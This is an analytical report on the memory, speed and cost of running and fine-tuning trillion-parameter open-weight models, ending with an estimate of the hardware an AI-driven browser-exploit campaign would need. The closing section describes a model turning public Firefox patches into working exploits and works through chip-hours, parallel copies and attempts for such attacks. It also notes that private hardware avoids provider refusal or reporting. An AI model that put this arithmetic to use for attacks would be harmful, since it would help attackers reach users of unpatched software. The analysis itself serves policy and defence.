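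| Four Mac Studios, 1.5 TB in all | Kimi K2 Thinking | 28.3 | 2.4 million |
| Server with eight H200s, 64 sessions | Kimi K2.5 or K2.6 | about 1,040 in all | 90 million |

The daily figures assume that the machine generates text without a break. Only the last row includes the time spent processing prompts. It comes from a SemiAnalysis test in which each prompt was 8,192 tokens long and each answer was 1,024.

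### What 346,000 tokens a day can do

APFrisco's Optane machine would generate about 260,000 words a day, roughly the length of three novels. The H200 server generates 260 times as much, but nearly all of the difference comes from batching 64 users together. Each user gets 16.7 tokens a second, only four times the Optane machine's speed and less than a single user gets from the one Mac Studio.

Home machines gain much less from batching. On the Mac Studio, running four sessions at once raised total output from 22 to 40.5 tokens a second. Four sessions use few of the same experts, so they share few weight reads. With dozens of sessions, the bottleneck is likely to be arithmetic speed.

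The H200 server generates 346,000 tokens in five and a half minutes, which costs about one dollar at SemiAnalysis's cost figure of $1.41 per chip per hour. Someone who can easily rent a server has no economic reason to build the slow machine. It makes sense for a hobbyist, someone with private data, or someone whom a cloud provider would refuse or report.

At four tokens a second, a 1,000-token answer takes about four minutes. A report of 50,000 tokens, drafts included, takes three and a half hours, so it can run overnight. Models that reason at length take longer because they generate reasoning tokens before the answer. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model, averaged 18,587 reasoning tokens per question on competition mathematics and 6,071 on hard science questions. At four tokens a second, that reasoning would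 take 77 minutes per mathematics question and 25 minutes per science question.

Long prompts are a bigger obstacle, because reading them takes a lot of arithmetic and home hardware does arithmetic slowly. AMD's four desktops took 40 seconds to read 4,096 tokens, 91 seconds for 8,192 and 239 seconds for 16,384, so each doubling of the length more than doubled the wait. After the longest prompt, about 12,000 words, a 500-token answer would take only another minute to write. The Mac Studio reads about 250 tokens a second, so it would need a little over a minute to read the same prompt. The 64 GB laptop running K3 reads 0.47 tokens a second and would need almost ten hours.

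Coding agents are therefore a poor fit, because their context can reach 300,000 tokens. AMD's cluster would take 73 minutes to read that much even at the speed it reached with 16,384 tokens, and it would probably be slower. With a KV cache, the agent doesn't have to reread old text, but it still has to wait for the cluster to read each new file or test result. The machines are also too slow for work that needs thousands of attempts or quick replies to a person or another computer. They are usable for a small number of tasks with short inputs and no urgent deadline.

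### What compression costs in quality

Moonshot publishes Kimi K2.5 at 4 bits per weight, so a machine with enough memory for the original files can run it with no loss of quality. Machines with less memory need a compressed version. The one used on AMD's desktops is labelled 2-bit, but at 375 GB for a trillion weights it averages 3 bits per weight, because the compression keeps more sensitive parts at higher precision.

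Lian and colleagues tested several compression methods on models of 4 to 30 billion parameters. Qwen3-30B averaged 74.8 on six reasoning benchmarks at full precision and between 74.1 and 77.3 at 4 bits, depending on the method. Differences of that size are mostly noise, because each benchmark had at most 100 questions. At 3 bits the choice of method mattered a great deal, with scores ranging from 64.4 to 74.7. The 4-billion-parameter model's score fell further, from 72.5 to between 45.7 and 67.1.

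Compressed models also generate more reasoning tokens, which can cancel out the speed gained from compression. At 3 bits, Qwen3-30B generated 19% to 60% more reasoning tokens, and the smallest model generated up to four times as many. In one test, the 4-bit version of the smallest model generated tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as the original but took 292 seconds to finish a benchmark, compared with 285 for the original. The extra tokens cause a serious delay on a machine that generates four to nine tokens a second.

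Below 3 bits the damage is much greater. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models, compressed to 2 bits, on 500 mathematics problems. The 8-billion-parameter model solved 17.2% and the 32-billion one 65.0%. Often the model had found the right answer but kept checking it, or got stuck in a loop until it ran out of tokens. When software detected the loops and either took an earlier answer or used the uncompressed model, the smaller model's score rose to 74.2%. The larger one reached 87.2% when the uncompressed model also wrote a short plan first. The operator still has to keep the uncompressed model available, so these fixes save time rather than memory and would be little help to someone who compressed the model because the original didn't fit.

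Better compression recovers some of the loss. *ProQuant* (2026) presents a compression method for mixture-of-experts models. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with its experts reduced to an average of 1.5 bits scored 67.3 across six benchmarks, compared with 80.9 at full precision. Training a model to work at low precision can recover more. In *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model at 2 bits solved 4.8% of a set of mathematics problems after ordinary compression and 78.3% after such training. But the training needs far more hardware than running the model.

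The largest model in these tests had 35 billion parameters. Larger models lost less quality than smaller ones, so a trillion-parameter model at 3 bits may well lose less than Qwen3-30B did, but this is an extrapolation that the speed records for home machines don't test. The WASTE developers checked that their program computes K3 correctly and got results almost identical to a reference program's. That check covers software errors, but it doesn't measure how compressing the experts to 3 bits affects K3's answers. The compression changed the experts' weights by 19% on average.

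### Models that fit on one gaming card

A smaller model that fits entirely in a gaming card's memory avoids both the slow memory and the heavy compression, but it is much less capable than the best models of its day. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models that fit on one top gaming card took 6 to 12 months to reach a level of performance first reached by the best models of any kind. The average lag was 7.4 months on a test of hard science questions and 12.4 months in user ratings. The latest card in the comparison was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500 and can hold about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits.

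The true lag is probably longer. Epoch AI notes that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. Epoch also based its size limit on texts of 8,000 tokens, and a model that reasons for 20,000 tokens leaves less memory for weights. The data end in August 2025, so they don't cover the large gains of 2026.

With no limit on size, open-weight models have been closer to the frontier, trailing the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's general index of capability. In hacking skills, the gap was 6 to 7 months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Machines like APFrisco's can run the large open-weight models, so their owners can have a model about four months behind the frontier instead of 6 to 12 months behind, but must wait much longer for each answer.

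In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) argues that small models already make compute-based rules inadequate. He analysed the scores of more than 5,000 open models on a public leaderboard and found that the size needed for a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. He then estimated how much computing an AI model would need to reproduce the material used in past cases of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and faked images. One Nvidia V100, an old data-centre chip, or one Apple desktop could produce nearly all of it, and neither is under export control. Ten V100s, which Puri says sell for a few thousand dollars on eBay, would exceed even his highest estimates.

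Puri thinks lowering the thresholds to catch such machines would not work, because ordinary research and business uses need more computing than the campaigns he studied. He accepts that limits on computing power still restrain mass surveillance and other harms that grow with scale, but a disinformation campaign can be small. His example from the time of the Brexit referendum had 50,000 to 100,000 posts. At 50 tokens each, 100,000 posts come to 5 million tokens, which the Optane machine could generate in about two weeks and a small model on a gaming card could generate much faster.

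Puri's estimates show that the hardware could produce the material, but not that the campaigns would succeed. He assumes models under 30 billion parameters and concedes that their ability to carry out such campaigns is not fully proven. He also concedes that developers may have tuned models to the leaderboard's tests. According to Epoch AI, the leaderboard closed in February 2025, so the tenfold shrinkage describes an earlier period than the paper's January 2026 date suggests. But his 30-billion-parameter limit understates what a patient owner of consumer hardware can run, since APFrisco's machine held a model more than 30 times that size.

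## Fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model

The machines described so far run a model as its developer left it. Making the model better at a particular kind of work requires fine-tuning, which is further training that changes its weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Both methods usually take a tiny fraction of the original training run's computation, but each step can need far more memory than inference.

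### Sixteen bytes per parameter

Training works backwards through the model to calculate a gradient for each weight, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the error in the output. This calculation uses the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, so the chips have to keep them in memory. During inference, the chips can discard most activations after each layer.

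An optimiser then uses the gradients to adjust the weights. The usual one, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight: one of its recent gradients, which smooths out noise, and one of their squares, which sets the size of the adjustment. Many adjustments are too small to register in a 16-bit number, so the software also keeps a 32-bit master copy of each weight. With 16-bit gradients and 32-bit averages, the sum is

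$$\underbrace{2}_{\text{weight}}+\underbrace{2}_{\text{gradient}}+\underbrace{4}_{\text{master copy}}+\underbrace{4+4}_{\text{Adam's averages}}=16\ \text{bytes per parameter}$$

Fine-tuning one trillion parameters therefore takes 16 TB of memory, which fills 200 H100s. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take about 45 TB, which fills 560 H100s or 156 B300s, although eight B300s can run the model. The fine-tuning counts leave no room for activations.

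*LoRA Without Regret*, an article by the American AI company Thinking Machines, says full fine-tuning usually requires about ten times as many chips as running the same model. That is about right for a model served at 16 bits, which takes 8 times as much memory to fine-tune as to serve, but the ratio rises to 32 for a model served at 4 bits.

The calculation agrees fairly well with practice. Jiang (2026), in *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning at Trillion-Parameter Scale*, gives a minimum of 288 A100s, older chips with 80 GB of memory each, for reinforcement learning on all the weights of Kimi K2 Thinking, with 256 for training and 32 for running the model. At 16 bytes each, the model's 1.04 trillion parameters would fill 208 of the training chips, which leaves each of the 256 about 15 GB for activations. Jiang's figure assumes texts of only 4,000 tokens.

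Activations grow with the amount of text, and inefficient software can make them much larger. *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) describes how Applied Compute, a company that trains models for customers, fine-tuned all of K3's weights. With about 100,000 tokens on each chip, the standard code for a single function in the expert layers used more than 100 GB per chip, because it saved six 32-bit copies of an intermediate result. The company rewrote the function to save only its 16-bit input and recalculate the rest during the backward pass. This freed about 90 GB per chip, a third of a B300's memory.

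The 16 bytes per parameter can also be reduced. Feng and Bertoncini store Adam's averages at 16 bits and keep them, with the master copy, in the servers' ordinary memory. This originally took 12 bytes of that memory per parameter, including a buffer for gradients, but transferring the gradients in small pieces cut it to roughly 8. For K3 that is still 22 TB. Twelve servers, each with eight chips and 2 TB of ordinary memory, could hold it, for a total of 96 chips instead of 156.

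Fireworks' *Own Your AI* reports training all the weights of Kimi K2.5 on 64 B200s. These chips have 12.3 TB of memory in total, less than 12 bytes per parameter, so some of the training data structures must be in smaller formats or off the chips. Fireworks sells this as a service and has a commercial interest in the claim, but the arithmetic is plausible. A team with good engineers can fully fine-tune a trillion-parameter model with well under 200 chips, though not within the chip memory of one or two servers.

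### Training a small addition

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this cost by leaving the original weights frozen. A layer of the model multiplies the numbers it receives by a large matrix of weights, W. LoRA adds a correction to W, made by multiplying two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If W has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns, so the product BA has the same shape as W. The rank r is a small number that the user chooses, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. B starts as all zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. The software then calculates gradients only for A and B, and Adam adjusts only those, so W needs no master copy or running averages.

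K3's expert matrices measure 3,584 by 3,072, going by the dimensions that LMSYS and Feng and Bertoncini give, so each has 11.0 million weights. At rank 32, A and B together have

$$32 \times (3{,}584 + 3{,}072) = 212{,}992 \text{ parameters}$$

or 1.9% as many. Training the full matrix takes 176 MB at 16 bytes per parameter. With LoRA, the frozen matrix takes 22 MB at 16 bits and the additions take 3.4 MB. If the frozen matrix stays at 4 bits, the total is about 9 MB.

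These additions are still large in total because K3 has 247,296 such matrices, three for each of the 896 experts in each of 92 layers. LMSYS saves some memory by sharing one of the two thin matrices among all the experts in a layer. With that design, a rank-32 adapter (a trained set of A and B matrices) has about 24 billion parameters for the experts alone and takes up 49 GB at 16 bits. Fireworks' *Make Kimi K3 Yours* says an adapter is only megabytes, but one that covers all of K3's experts this way would take up 1.5 GB even at rank 1.

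Thinking Machines calculates that LoRA also needs only slightly more than two-thirds as many operations as full training. About a third of the operations in full training only compute the weights' gradients, and LoRA skips these for the frozen weights.

Fine-tuning is also possible on much cheaper hardware, but it is slow. KTransformers, an open-source project, splits the work between gaming graphics cards and a server's ordinary memory, an approach similar to APFrisco's Optane machine. With LoRA, it can fine-tune DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, using 70 GB of memory on the cards and 1.3 TB in the server. The 1.3 TB is almost exactly the model's size at 16 bits, so a trillion-parameter model would need about 2 TB of server memory.

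### Runs on Kimi models

The best-documented run, described by LMSYS, trained K3 itself for 12 hours using reinforcement learning and a rank-32 adapter. It used 64 GB300s in 16 servers of four. At each of 60 steps, the model wrote 64 answers to mathematics problems, each up to 4,096 tokens long, and a single update followed. Its score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 13 to 23. The test counted any solution longer than 4,096 tokens as wrong, so some of the gain may have come from shorter answers rather than better mathematics.

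LMSYS doesn't give a cost. The run took 768 chip-hours, which would cost between $1,700 and $2,300 at SemiAnalysis's figures for B300 rents. It was a demonstration and used little of the chips' capacity. The model generated at most 15.7 million tokens in the 12 hours. At the speed Umans measured on its eight-chip server, 64 B300s could generate that many in 36 minutes. A run tuned for cost would probably need far fewer chip-hours.

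A customer can pay much less. Fireworks quotes about $65 for a small reinforcement-learning run on K3 with LoRA, which covers 20 steps and 860,000 training tokens and takes 30 to 60 minutes. The price includes generating answers. Fireworks gives two examples, both simple games. In one, K3 had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and its average score rose from about 80% to nearly 100% within ten steps.

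That price depends on many customers sharing one copy of the frozen weights, which can serve all their adapters at once, so nobody pays for idle chips. Thinking Machines, which launched a LoRA training service called Tinker in October 2025, also lists this sharing as an advantage of LoRA. Kellogg (2025), in *ThinkyMachines*, describes the business idea as making LoRA easy for companies, since it works well for most of them. Someone who can't use such a service needs access to a whole machine, even for a $65 job.

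Fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model may not require a very large machine. BestHub's *How Mind Lab Trained a Trillion‑Parameter Agentic Memory* describes reinforcement learning with LoRA on Kimi K2, using 64 H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. xyzlabs's *Orbit Claims Single-Node RL Post-Training for Trillion-Parameter AI Models* reports that the developers of Orbit, a more recent program from SphereLab, ran stable reinforcement learning on Kimi K2.6 and say that models of this size fit on one server with eight B200s. That server has only about 1.5 bytes of chip memory per parameter, so it can't hold the full training state for every weight.

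| Model | What changes | Chips | Chip memory | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | All weights | 288 A100s | 23 TB | Jiang |
| Kimi K2.5 | All weights | 64 B200s | 12.3 TB | Fireworks |
| Kimi K3 | LoRA adapter | 64 GB300s | 18.4 TB | LMSYS |
| Kimi K2 | LoRA adapter | 64 H800s | 5.1 TB | BestHub |
| Kimi K2.6 | Not all weights, judging by memory | 8 B200s | 1.5 TB | xyzlabs |

### Reinforcement learning is mostly inference

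Before each update in reinforcement learning, the model generates the answers it will be trained on, called rollouts. This is ordinary inference, so a serving program has to produce them one token at a time. The trainer can then process the tokens of the finished rollouts in parallel, much as in prefill.

*Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025) measured how long generation and training each took at Moonshot, using 256 H800s to train Kimi K2 to reason about mathematics. Each round consisted of 6,400 answers averaging 38,959 tokens, or about 250 million tokens. Generating the answers took 87% of the time, training on them 10%, and sending the new weights to the serving program 3%. Training does about three times as much arithmetic per token as generation, yet it took only about a ninth as long.

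Some of the training time was spent waiting, because answers ranged from a few hundred tokens to about 96,000 and no update could start until the longest was finished. In runs on two smaller models, the last tenth of the answers took up to half of the generation time. Better scheduling and speculative decoding made generation 53% faster for Kimi K2.

Inference takes up a larger share of training when answers are longer. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) collects earlier measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and, for long answers, over 90%. Its own smaller tests gave 49%, or 58% with longer reasoning. It is therefore fair to describe training a model to reason at length as "mostly inference", but less so for short tasks.

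An operator can alternate between training and serving on the same chips, as Moonshot and LMSYS did. In LMSYS's run, the serving program needed up to 225 of the 277 GiB on each chip and the trainer needed about 155, so they couldn't run at the same time. An operator can instead use separate chips for serving. The 32 inference chips in Jiang's minimum can hold the model but can't keep 256 training chips busy. If the work resembled Moonshot's, generating the answers would take roughly 70 times as long as training on them.

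Quantisation makes the serving fleet smaller. According to Feng and Bertoncini, K3 would need four B300 servers at 16 bits, but only one or two at 4 bits. Quantisation also risks making the serving program and the trainer calculate slightly different results. In a mixture-of-experts model, a rounding error can change which of two closely scored experts is chosen, so that the trainer adjusts experts that did not produce the answer. For K3, though, the 4-bit version's results were about as close to the trainer's as the 16-bit version's were. As a further safeguard, Jiang recommends recording the experts used for each token and making the trainer use the same ones.

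The fleet doesn't need to be near the trainer. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, a maker of coding tools, turned Kimi K2.5 into its own coding model by training all the weights. After each step, the trainer uploaded only the differences from the previous version to ordinary cloud storage. Although every weight could change, the differences compressed to a few gigabytes. Clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded them and generated the next answers, without a direct connection to the trainer. Fireworks, which ran these clusters, says there were three to four of them and that the same chips also served Cursor's customers.

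So only the trainer needs a tightly connected group of chips. But an agent that learns by doing also needs an environment to act in. Cursor gave each attempt its own virtual computer, with a browser and a full set of programming tools, and its system can manage hundreds of thousands of these per cluster. These virtual computers run on ordinary processors, which are not included in a count of accelerators.

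### When LoRA is enough

Thinking Machines compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512, on models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. LoRA matched full fine-tuning in supervised training on small and medium-sized datasets, and it did so even at rank 1 in reinforcement learning on mathematics.

The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning of this kind supplies very little information. Each attempt ends in a single score, worth about one bit. One of the experiments used 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, which yields about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters, which is ample room to store that information.

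Supervised training supplies far more information, up to about one bit per token, and LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning once the data exceed what the adapter can hold. Earlier research cited by Thinking Machines found that networks can store about two bits per parameter. By that measure, the 24-billion-parameter adapter for K3 could absorb about 49 billion tokens, a small fraction of the trillions used in original training. This estimate is very rough because memorising text is not the same as learning from it. LoRA also did worse with large batches of examples and when applied only to the attention layers.

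Other researchers are less favourable to LoRA. *LoFT* (2025), which proposes an improved version, notes that LoRA can be less accurate than full fine-tuning and often learns more slowly. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weights with very different structures. Differences in settings may explain part of the disagreement. Many earlier studies applied LoRA only to attention layers, and Thinking Machines found that LoRA needs a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) about ten times that of full fine-tuning. However, Thinking Machines tested models far smaller than a trillion parameters, and neither the LMSYS run nor the Fireworks examples included a full fine-tune for comparison.

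Fireworks, which sells both methods, recommends LoRA for a single, well-defined task. Hardware close to what inference needs is probably enough for that. Fireworks suggests full training for many unrelated tasks at once, a new language or field, or continued training on large amounts of text. Cursor took the last approach, continuing the original training with a focus on code before using reinforcement learning. Its model scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 36.0 for Kimi K2.5.

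## The Firefox exploit experiment and what a dangerous task consumes

Holding a model in memory takes a fixed amount of hardware, but the task determines how long that hardware must run and how many copies of the model must run on it. Measurements for harmful tasks are rare. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI published one of the most useful, reporting what it cost to have GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, attack the Firefox web browser.

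### Six Firefox versions and Chrome

Mozilla publishes the source code of Firefox security fixes before it delivers the fixes to users. During this interval, called the patch gap, an attacker can learn about a flaw that users' browsers still have. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM 5.3 could produce an exploit, a working attack on a software flaw, before the gap closed. To simulate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources, they gave the model up to 48 hours per Firefox version and only the information that was public when that version came out.

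GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case, opening a web page would have sent a file from the user's computer to the attacker. The attacks cost about $1,000 in computing per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

The researchers spent over $100,000 on Firefox altogether, including preliminary tests and work on a realistic offline environment. The $1,000 is therefore the cost of repeating a method that already works. Someone without that method would pay more, though probably less than a research team that also has to document its results.

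Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after the team spent around $100,000 on computing. Ament and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a more capable open-weight model might succeed. They mention Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due a few days later. The Firefox result may not last, because the attacks on the latest versions relied partly on a previously undisclosed flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it.

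The whole experiment took place inside governed channels. The team bought access to GLM 5.3 from online services and described the work as a security exercise. No provider, including Z.ai, refused or raised an alarm. An attacker would need private hardware only if such services began to refuse or report this work.

### From dollars to chips

A bill in dollars can be turned into chips with an assumed rent of $2 to $3 per chip-hour. That matches the B300 rents quoted earlier, and Anthropic's researchers reported about $4,400 for 2,200 chip-hours in their own work on GLM 5.3, which is $2 an hour. For one Firefox version,

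$$\frac{\$1{,}000}{\$2\text{ to }\$3\text{ per chip-hour}} \approx 330\text{ to }500\text{ chip-hours}$$

Spread over 48 hours, that requires 7 to 10 chips, or about one eight-chip server. All six versions together require 2,000 to 3,000 chip-hours. Mozilla released them over 39 days, so a single server spending 48 hours on each would have been idle for more than two thirds of that period.

The Chrome budget is a hundred times larger, at 33,000 to 50,000 chip-hours. That would occupy 46 to 69 chips, or six to nine servers, for a month.

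Other hacking tasks cost far less. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on tasks that the compared models solved reliably. GLM 5.2, the predecessor of GLM 5.3, cost about $6 per task, compared with $15 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In a separate comparison, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

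Anthropic's researchers obtained an exploit for an already public flaw for $20.40, according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026) reports that the exploit targeted Chrome and that the researchers used the smaller GLM 5.3 Flash at Z.ai's own service prices.

| Task | Model | Cost | Chip-hours at $2–3 | Time on one eight-chip server |
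|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single hacking task, AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | about 0.1 | about 1 minute |
| Single hacking task, AISI | GLM 5.2 | $6 | 2–3 | 15–23 minutes |
| Exploit for a public Chrome flaw | GLM 5.3 Flash | $20.40 | 7–10 | about 1 hour |
| One Firefox version | GLM 5.3 | $1,000 | 330–500 | 42–63 hours |
| Chrome attempts, all failed | GLM 5.3 | $100,000 | 33,000–50,000 | 6–9 months |

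Chrome appears in the table twice, with costs that differ about 5,000-fold. Anthropic's model started from a flaw that was already public, whereas Epoch AI's model had to find a way into the current version. Knowing only the target therefore helps little in estimating the hardware an attack needs.

These costs are also likely to fall quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes an estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance has dropped 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a $1,000 attack would cost about $77 a year later. The estimate is based on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, so it may not hold for hacking. Lower prices also don't reduce the amount of memory GLM 5.3 needs.

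### GLM 5.3 fits on one server

Z.ai announced GLM 5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM 5.3 uses the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM 5.2, and that Z.ai attributes all the improvement to further training.

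At 16 bits per weight, 700 billion parameters take up 1.4 TB, which fits on one B300 server. At 8 bits they take up 700 GB, which fits on one H200 server with 428 GB to spare but needs nine H100s, and therefore two H100 servers. At 4 bits they take up 350 GB, which fits on one H100 server with 290 GB to spare. They would also fit in the 512 GB of memory in a Mac Studio. The parameter count is a round number, but the same servers would be large enough for 750 billion parameters.

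GLM 5.3 Flash is less than half that size, with 320 billion parameters according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At 4 bits it takes up 160 GB, which leaves 32 GB free on one B200.

GLM 5.3 is much better at hacking than GLM 5.2 but needs no more memory, so a server bought in June to run the older model could run the newer one by the end of the summer. In July, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM 5.2's hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). Anthropic later gave several models 100 tasks that required taking full control of a running program. Blanco reports that Opus 4.6 and GLM 5.2 never succeeded, while GLM 5.3 did in 4% of attempts.

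### What service prices leave out

The conversion from dollars to chips assumes that a private server uses its chips as efficiently as a commercial service. EvoLink, which resells access to models, lists GLM 5.3 at $1.40 per million tokens read and $4.40 per million written. Such low prices depend on batching. They also include the provider's profit and other costs, so a busy fleet uses somewhat fewer chip-hours than the conversion gives.

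A server running only one session uses far more chip-hours per token. OpenZeka's B300 server ran Kimi K3 at 101 tokens a second for one user and at 27 tokens a second each for 64 users, so a single session used 17 times as many chip-hours per token as 64 sessions did. GLM 5.3 has a quarter of K3's parameters and is probably faster, but it should benefit from batching in a similar way.

Whether this matters for the Firefox attack depends on what the $1,000 paid for. If it all went to output, it would buy 227 million tokens. One session generating 101 tokens a second would need 26 days to produce that many, far over the attack's 48-hour limit. If the work could be split among 64 simultaneous sessions, the same server would finish in 37 hours.

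Agents usually spend much more on reading than on writing, because at each step they send the service the whole conversation so far. If an agent has 150,000 tokens of text and writes 1,500 more at each step, a step costs about 22 cents at full price, with less than one cent going to writing. A thousand dollars then pays for about 4,600 steps and 6.9 million written tokens. A lone server with a KV cache avoids that rereading, and at 101 tokens a second it would finish the writing in 19 hours. That leaves 29 hours for reading new material and running tests.

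Many services charge less for text they have recently processed. With that discount, the same bill would cover more steps, so a single server would have more work to do. One eight-chip server is a reasonable estimate for repeating the Firefox attack if the agent mostly rereads its own history or if several sessions can share the work. That estimate would be too low if a single session had to write a long chain of reasoning from beginning to end.

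### How many copies a task needs

The number of copies that must run at once follows from the amount of work, the speed of each copy and the deadline:

$$\text{copies} = \frac{\text{total work}}{\text{speed per copy} \times \text{time allowed}}$$

A copy here means a session, not an instance. In the example with 227 million written tokens, one copy at 27 tokens a second writes 4.7 million tokens in 48 hours, so the job needs 49 copies, which would all fit on one server. The formula has to use the speed under load. A session that has the server to itself writes 101 tokens a second, and using that speed would give only 13 copies, but 13 copies sharing the server would each run more slowly than that.

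Defenders often set an attacker's deadline, because an exploit loses most of its value once users have the fix. Firefox and Chrome both now release updates every week. If defenders cut the time available from 48 hours to 12, the same work would need 195 copies and just over three servers' worth of capacity. Faster updates increase the hardware an attacker needs, provided the work can be divided among copies.

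### When most attempts fail

The formula counts the work for one attempt, and the Firefox method was unusual because it worked every time. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published in September, reports Anthropic's tests of the model. One test used ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can develop a complete exploit when given a vulnerability, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Blanco reports that GLM 5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12.2%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking skills, succeeded in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

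If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then on average it takes 1/p attempts to get one success. For a 90% chance of at least one,

$$\text{attempts} = \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln(1-p)}$$

At a 12.2% success rate, that means 18 attempts. At the 4% that GLM 5.3 reached on Anthropic's harder tasks, it means 57, and at 1% it would mean 230.

AISI's tests, which allow 2.5 million tokens per attempt and five attempts per task, give an idea of the size of one attempt. Even if the model wrote all of those tokens itself, a copy running at 27 tokens a second would finish an attempt in 26 hours. A server with 64 copies could therefore make all 57 attempts within 48 hours. A lower success rate requires more copies, but no more hardware until the first server is full. At a success rate of 1%, the attacker would need four servers.

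This arithmetic overstates the attacker's chances because it wrongly assumes that attempts at the same target are independent. An average of 12% could mean that one attempt in eight succeeds on every task, or that the model always solves an eighth of the tasks and never solves the rest. In the second case, running more copies would achieve nothing. The truth must be somewhere between the two. Epoch AI's failure with Chrome shows that an attacker can spend a hundred times the cost of a Firefox exploit and still fail.

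More time also brings diminishing returns. Tripling the time allowed increased the number of exploit tasks GLM 5.3 completed by 24%, from 105 in two hours, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, to 130 in six hours, according to eWeek.

Published success rates for the same model can differ greatly. Z.ai reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4% for GLM 5.3, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. At a 54.4% success rate, three attempts would give a 90% chance of success, compared with 18 attempts at Anthropic's lower rate for GLM 5.3. Anthropic counted only complete exploits, while Z.ai's score probably includes credit for partial progress, so Anthropic's rate is safer for estimating hardware.

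Other assessments of the model don't give a success rate to use in the formula. Fasano and colleagues quote CAISI's September finding that GLM 5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking, and Blanco adds that CAISI placed it about four months behind the American frontier. The security firm Irregular found that GLM 5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). "At least once" could mean one success in two attempts or one in fifty, and the hardware needed would differ accordingly.

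### Work that can be divided

Anthropic's search for unknown enzyme systems, which it described in September 2026, was a much larger job. About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours, for a total of about 20,000 agent-hours. A single agent running continuously would have needed about two years and three months.

The model's size is unknown, so we can only guess what hardware this search used. If the agents ran like Kimi K3 on OpenZeka's server, with 64 agents per server, they would have needed 15 servers, or 120 chips. Umans' faster setup, which spreads 64 users across two servers, would have needed 240 chips. The search would then have used between 2,500 and 5,000 chip-hours, 5 to 15 times as many as one Firefox version. It would have needed fewer chips if the agents spent part of their time waiting for a database to respond.

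A database search is easy to divide among agents because each can examine one part without knowing what the others have found. Many tasks are harder to divide. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that even after AI has automated research and millions of virtual researchers are at work, progress may still be limited by how well people or machines can divide the work, coordinate it and recombine the results. The report concerns AI research, but the same limits apply to an attacker running many agents on a server.

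For a job that is partly sequential, the simplest version of the limit is

$$\text{time} \geq \text{sequential part} + \frac{\text{divisible part}}{\text{copies}}$$

where both parts are measured in hours for one copy. Suppose that 12 hours of a 48-hour job have to happen in order. Four copies would finish it in 21 hours and 36 copies in 13, but a thousand copies would still need more than 12.

Writing an exploit is largely sequential. GLM 5.3 had to try something, find out why it failed and use the answer to choose the next step, so extra copies couldn't work on successive steps at the same time. Extra copies can make separate attempts at the whole job, which raises the chance that one succeeds or finishes early. Shortening a single attempt requires faster output from one session, which depends more on software such as speculative decoding than on extra chips.

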